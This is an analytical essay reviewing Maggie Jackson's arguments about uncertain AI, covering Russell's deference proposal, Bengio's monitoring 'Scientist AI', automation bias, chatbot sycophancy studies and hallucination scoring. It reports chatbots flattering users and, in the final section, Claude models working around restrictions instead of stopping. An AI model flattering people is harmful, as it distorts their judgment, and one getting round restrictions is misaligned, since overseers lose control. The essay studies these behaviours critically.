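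Jackson writes that openly uncertain models "already are being used to bolster AI-assisted drug discovery". The peptide work is at an earlier stage than that suggests. Jackson quotes Nikolay Malkin, who was lead author on *Trajectory balance* (2022). That paper scores a peptide only by the probability that another trained model gives to its being antimicrobial. *Beyond the Proxy* (2025) uses the peptide task as a benchmark for comparing algorithms. Jackson also calls uncertainty "an engine of transparency", but Jain and colleagues measure the candidates' scores, diversity and novelty, which don't show whether people can follow the model's reasoning.

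Bengio has since applied the idea of considering many explanations to AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. The system could estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

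Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a safer kind of AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By July 2026, LawZero had produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for an AI that would monitor and block other models, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). The system was still being built in November.

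Jackson wrote her essays before this proposal and treats Bengio's work and Russell's as parts of one movement, but they have turned out to be rather different. Russell wants a machine that acts for people while being unsure what they want. Bengio wants one that is unsure how the world works and has no aims in it.

### The police robot

A system that blocks risky actions needs a cut-off, which can hide the system's uncertainty. Julian Hough, a British computer scientist, gave Jackson the hypothetical example of a police robot programmed to act whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident that it has found a suspect. If the robot is 60 per cent confident and acts without reporting its uncertainty, the people around it will not know that there was a 40 per cent chance it had the wrong person. Jackson's interview is the only source for the example.

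A cut-off of 50 per cent treats the harm of stopping someone innocent as equal to the benefit of stopping a suspect. Let *p* be the probability that the robot has the right person, *B* the benefit and *H* the harm. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when *p* is above *H* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm is nine times as great as the benefit, the cut-off should be 90 per cent, and the robot should not act when *p* is only 60 per cent.

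A robot that reports being 60 per cent confident lets a human partner apply a stricter standard. But it can still act on the wrong cut-off, because the right one depends on what people value, which Russell thinks designers should not assume they know.

### Which kind of uncertainty each example has

| Example | Goal uncertainty | Factual uncertainty | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug-carrying arm | In part: it revises one estimate of what the person wants | No | No |
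| Armbands, cleaning tasks | In part: it is unsure which movements its teacher wants | No | Yes, through pressure |
| Armbands, mock weld | No: the researchers set the prompts | No | Yes, through pressure |
| Robots with a moral dilemma | No | No | Yes, from a script |
| GFlowNet peptide search | No | Yes, about the peptides' scores | Indirectly, through varied candidates |
| Police robot | No | Yes, about who the person is | Only if its designers provide for it |

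The argument for deference requires a machine that weighs several possible goals against one another, and none of these does. The Skeptic essay goes directly from the mug experiment to the claim that such AI will probably accept being shut down, although the experiment had no off switch.

Jackson mixes the kinds of uncertainty more freely in the Nautilus essay. She uses the police robot's doubt about facts as an example of doubt about aims. She also writes that people who work with uncertain robots do better at their tasks and see the robots as "smarter and more collaborative". The better performance and the collaboration match the mug experiment, while "smarter" matches the moral dilemma experiment. A reader would think that one kind of robot had produced all these results, but the mug robot never voiced any doubt, and the robot that did was not learning from anyone.

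The cleaning experiment with the armbands is Jackson's one good example of expressed doubt making a machine easier to teach. The signal was based on what the robot had failed to learn, and it helped people give better lessons.

### "Dozens of top laboratories"

Jackson makes two different claims about how widely this work has spread. In Nautilus, she writes that "dozens of top laboratories" are redesigning AI to be unsure of its aims. In Skeptic, she writes that dozens of laboratories are building AI that can convey its uncertainty in terms people understand. She does not list the laboratories in either essay.

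The Skeptic version is believable because Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues cite earlier attempts to convey a robot's learning or intentions through its movements, screens, projections and augmented-reality headsets. The Nautilus version has much less support. Of the projects Jackson describes in detail, only the work on teaching robots concerns what people want, and the researchers overlap. Losey, who worked on the armbands, was also joint first author of the mug paper.

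She also calls this "a watershed moment in the history of AI". It would be one only if the new designs changed the systems people use, and three years later no leading developer is known to train its models in Russell's way. Jackson's examples, mostly robot arms in university laboratories, were also unrepresentative of AI when her book came out. By late 2023, most people encountered AI as a chatbot.

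## Jackson on chatbots and human complacency, 2025–2026

Jackson discussed chatbots and AI-written search results in two short essays for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which publishes experts' answers to questions about AI and society. In the first, from January 2025, she asks for more doubt from both machines and people. In the second, written a year later, she focuses almost entirely on people.

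### From unsure machines to unsure people

Jackson (2025) argues that people solve hard problems slowly, through dead ends and detours, and that AI makes it tempting to skip this work. Quick thinking is useful in predictable settings, as when a doctor hears of chest pains and thinks of a heart attack. In an unfamiliar situation, a fast and authoritative-looking answer may discourage people from slowing down to examine the situation. She expects this to worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. She also calls this tendency "deference to the machine", whereas Russell wants machines to defer to people.

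Jackson connects human complacency to the fixed objectives given to AI. She writes that machines built to achieve objectives "model thinking that prioritizes snap judgment and single perspectives", and that people who work with them may come to value only results. Her answer is "skillful unsureness" for people, along with the effort by Russell and others to make AI "unsure in its aims and so more transparent, honest and interruptible".

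A fixed objective does not make a machine hasty. A chess program's objective is to win, and it may examine millions of positions before it moves. Jackson cites no study in which people picked up a machine's style of thinking by working with it. The quick answers that worry her come more from how companies present their products than from fixed objectives. A company could, for example, move a summary to the bottom of the page without changing what its system is trained to achieve.

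A year later, Jackson (2026) writes that the "biggest danger in the coming years will be human complacency" in *Muster agency; avoid complacency*, an essay the center published in April 2026. People like ease because it saves energy, and technology companies supply it because it keeps users engaged. She wants more friction, meaning effort or delay deliberately left in a technology so that users stop to think. She sees a growing taste for friction in universities' return to oral and handwritten exams and in the popularity of cringe comedy. She does not oppose AI tools, which she counts among aids to thought going back to stone tablets, but she wants people to bring "human doubt, questioning and resistance" to them.

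In this second essay, Jackson doesn't mention Russell or machines that are unsure of their aims. She comes closest when she says that people who give up the illusion of a smooth and easy life "can better design AI". The center had asked about human resilience, which may explain the omission, though its 2025 question was also about people and she mentioned Russell in that answer. She returns to her position in *Distracted* that people must learn to manage their own minds whatever their software does for them, but she doesn't withdraw her earlier hope for machines.

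### Clicks under AI-written summaries

In the 2025 essay, Jackson points to Google's AI Overviews, machine-written summaries in the search results. She writes that people now click through to fewer websites, which indicates they spend even less time evaluating what they find. She gives no figures, but a later experiment confirms the drop in clicks.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States who kept a browser extension installed for up to two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to use Google as normal, to use it with the AI Overview summaries removed, or to use AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. About 42 per cent of searches triggered an Overview. On those searches, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for those for whom it was removed.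 That is a fall of 38 per cent, though the researchers gave 39.8 per cent in an article for ProMarket. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no Overview. Because people were assigned at random, Agarwal and Sen can attribute the fall to the Overviews.

Jackson's inference about evaluation is weaker. Someone who wants a shop's opening hours loses nothing by stopping at the summary, and someone who clicks on the first link may believe whatever they read there. To test automation bias directly, researchers would show people wrong answers and count how many they accepted.

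### Essays written with a chatbot

Jackson's main evidence in the 2026 essay comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She writes that students who used chatbots produced "homogenous, middle-of-the-road prose that they didn't really remember or value".

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups for that study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. One group wrote essays with a chatbot, one with a search engine and one without tools. Most participants were students from five Boston-area universities, according to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, and they had 20 minutes to answer a question from the SAT, an American college admission test. Each person wrote in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched, so chatbot users wrote unaided and unaided writers used the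 chatbot.

The researchers found that the chatbot users had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how activity in different parts of the brain is linked. These users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they wrote without the chatbot in the fourth session, their connectivity was still reduced in some frequency bands. The researchers call this kind of negative effect "cognitive debt".

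In *Comment on*, a critique of the study by Kosmyna and colleagues, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Some of its comparisons involve only two to four essays per group. They also question the brain results, because the study counted a connection only where it was significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections therefore did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the chatbot users had more such connections than the unaided writers.

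The difference in quoting is easier to interpret. Chatbot users did significantly worse than both other groups, but search engine users did as well as people who had no help. This counts against the idea that any outside help builds up cognitive debt. People are also likely to forget sentences they did not compose, which is different from losing the ability to write. Participants also answered questions about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but the MIT team did not report the results, as Stanković and colleagues point out. They add that the interviews asked whether people felt the essays were their own work, not whether they valued them.

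The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay while a chatbot helps to write it. Its evidence of lasting harm is much weaker, because it comes from the 18 people in the fourth session, who were writing on questions they had seen before. The MIT team also reported opposite quoting results for that session in two parts of the paper.

### AI use and critical thinking

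Jackson also writes that frequent AI users "often scored lower on tests of critical thinking". She names no study, but her wording fits *AI Tools in Society*, in which Gerlich gathered surveys and interviews from 666 people and found a negative correlation between frequent AI use and critical thinking. He examined cognitive offloading, or handing mental work over to a tool, as the link between the two. He later published a correction to one of the paper's tables.

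This result can't show that AI use weakens thinking, because the same correlation would appear if people who dislike hard thinking were quicker to hand it over to AI. Jackson reports the correlation accurately, but she treats it as a consequence by presenting it as part of the "upshot" of taking short cuts with chatbots.

Records from before and after chatbots arrived are more informative than a single survey. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. The timing points to AI as the cause, although nobody assigned these students to use it or not.

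Jackson is hopeful that complacency will fade, because users tend to "grow more intentional" some years after a technology's release. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI, offers little support for this. It found that responsible use did not automatically come with academic seniority or experience of the tools. The researchers raise the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand over work, get worse at doing it themselves, and so need to hand over more.

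### Chatbots that agree too much

Jackson's best evidence concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with or flattering its user. She writes that some popular models in 2025 were "50% more sycophantic than humans". The figure comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities. It is 49 per cent in the final version, which *Science* published in March 2026.

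Among replies that clearly did or did not approve of something the user had done or planned to do, they measured the share that approved. The figure is an average for 11 models, including GPT-4o. Approval is often the right response, and human advisers gave it in 39 per cent of such replies to ordinary requests for advice. A more telling test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had judged every poster at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

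Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out how such replies affect readers. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the difference, on a seven-point scale, between people who received approval and those who received disapproval.

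| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The researchers randomly assigned people to the two kinds of reply, so the differences can be attributed to the replies. The effect was smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments. All three measured people's intentions shortly after they read or chatted, not whether they later apologised.

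Jackson makes one mistake in reporting this work. She writes that people trusted "pandering models more than neutral ones", but the study compared them with models that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less so.

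The experiment with labelled replies raises a problem for her remedy, because general scepticism about AI did not protect participants from its influence. An AI system wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those who believed they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less and rated it lower, yet it influenced their judgment just as much.

Sycophancy is also a problem for Russell's proposal. His machine would learn what people want from their behaviour, and people in these experiments rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. A machine that took those ratings at face value would become increasingly confident that its users want flattery. Starting out unsure would help only if the machine allowed for the possibility that people like replies they would reject on reflection. Machines that learn from people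 can also learn their taste for easy answers, which is a better reason for Jackson to turn to human habits than any she offers.

### Who would add the friction

Jackson's evidence for friction is a study in which new users of a meditation app preferred a version with compulsory beginner tutorials. She does not identify the study, and users' preference for the tutorials does not show that the tutorials improved anyone's judgment.

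The search experiment supports her argument more, although Agarwal and Sen did not design it to test friction. Without a summary, people have to do more of the work of finding an answer. Yet participants without the Overviews searched just as often as the others and were no less satisfied with how easily they found information or with the quality of the results. Most did not realise what the researchers had changed. Some friction may therefore take away little that users value. People also did not simply accept the interface that did the most for them. Many of those assigned to AI Mode dropped out, and others tried to get around it with different extensions, though they may have resented the forced change more than the AI.

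A company whose chatbot disagrees more may lose users, since people who received flattering replies were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct sycophancy and suggest that regulators could require tests for it before a model's release. Jackson asks people to resist complacency but does not say who would make companies keep friction in chatbot conversations.

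### Why chatbots guess

A general distrust of AI gives people no idea which answers to check. A chatbot that expressed its uncertainty answer by answer could tell them. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this, because it gives no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model is 25 per cent sure of an answer:

- If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing is worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and "I don't know" is worth 0.
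- If a wrong answer also loses 1 point, guessing is worth 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5, and "I don't know" is the better choice.

Under the first rule, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Developers who train and compare models on such scores will therefore favour the ones that guess. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a model should guess only when its confidence is above *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 75 per cent for a penalty of 3. The police robot's cut-off follows from the same calculation. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in a test's instructions, so that a model can take it into account.

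If a model is 25 per cent sure of each of its answers to 100 questions, replacing them all with "I don't know" avoids about 75 wrong answers but also loses about 25 right ones. That is worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but not for somebody trying to remember the title of a film, who will recognise it on seeing it.

People may also hear that a machine is uncertain and not change what they do, as happened with the robot Pepper. A chatbot can at least be more specific than Pepper was, by pointing to the sentence that needs checking.

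### Restrictions as information about goals

Better scoring would address only uncertainty about facts, and recent evidence on uncertainty about goals is less encouraging for Jackson. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models mostly worked around restrictions where they should have stopped, with minimal effect on the outside world. The robot arm in Dragan's first clip likewise treated a push as only an obstacle. In Russell's theory, a restriction is evidence of what people want, and a machine unsure of its goal would have a reason to stop and ask. The cases do not prove that Claude lacked such doubt, since a model can be unsure of what people want and still mistake a deliberate barrier for a technical fault. A machine can learn from a barrier, as the second arm learned from a push, only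 if it recognises that somebody put the barrier there for a reason.
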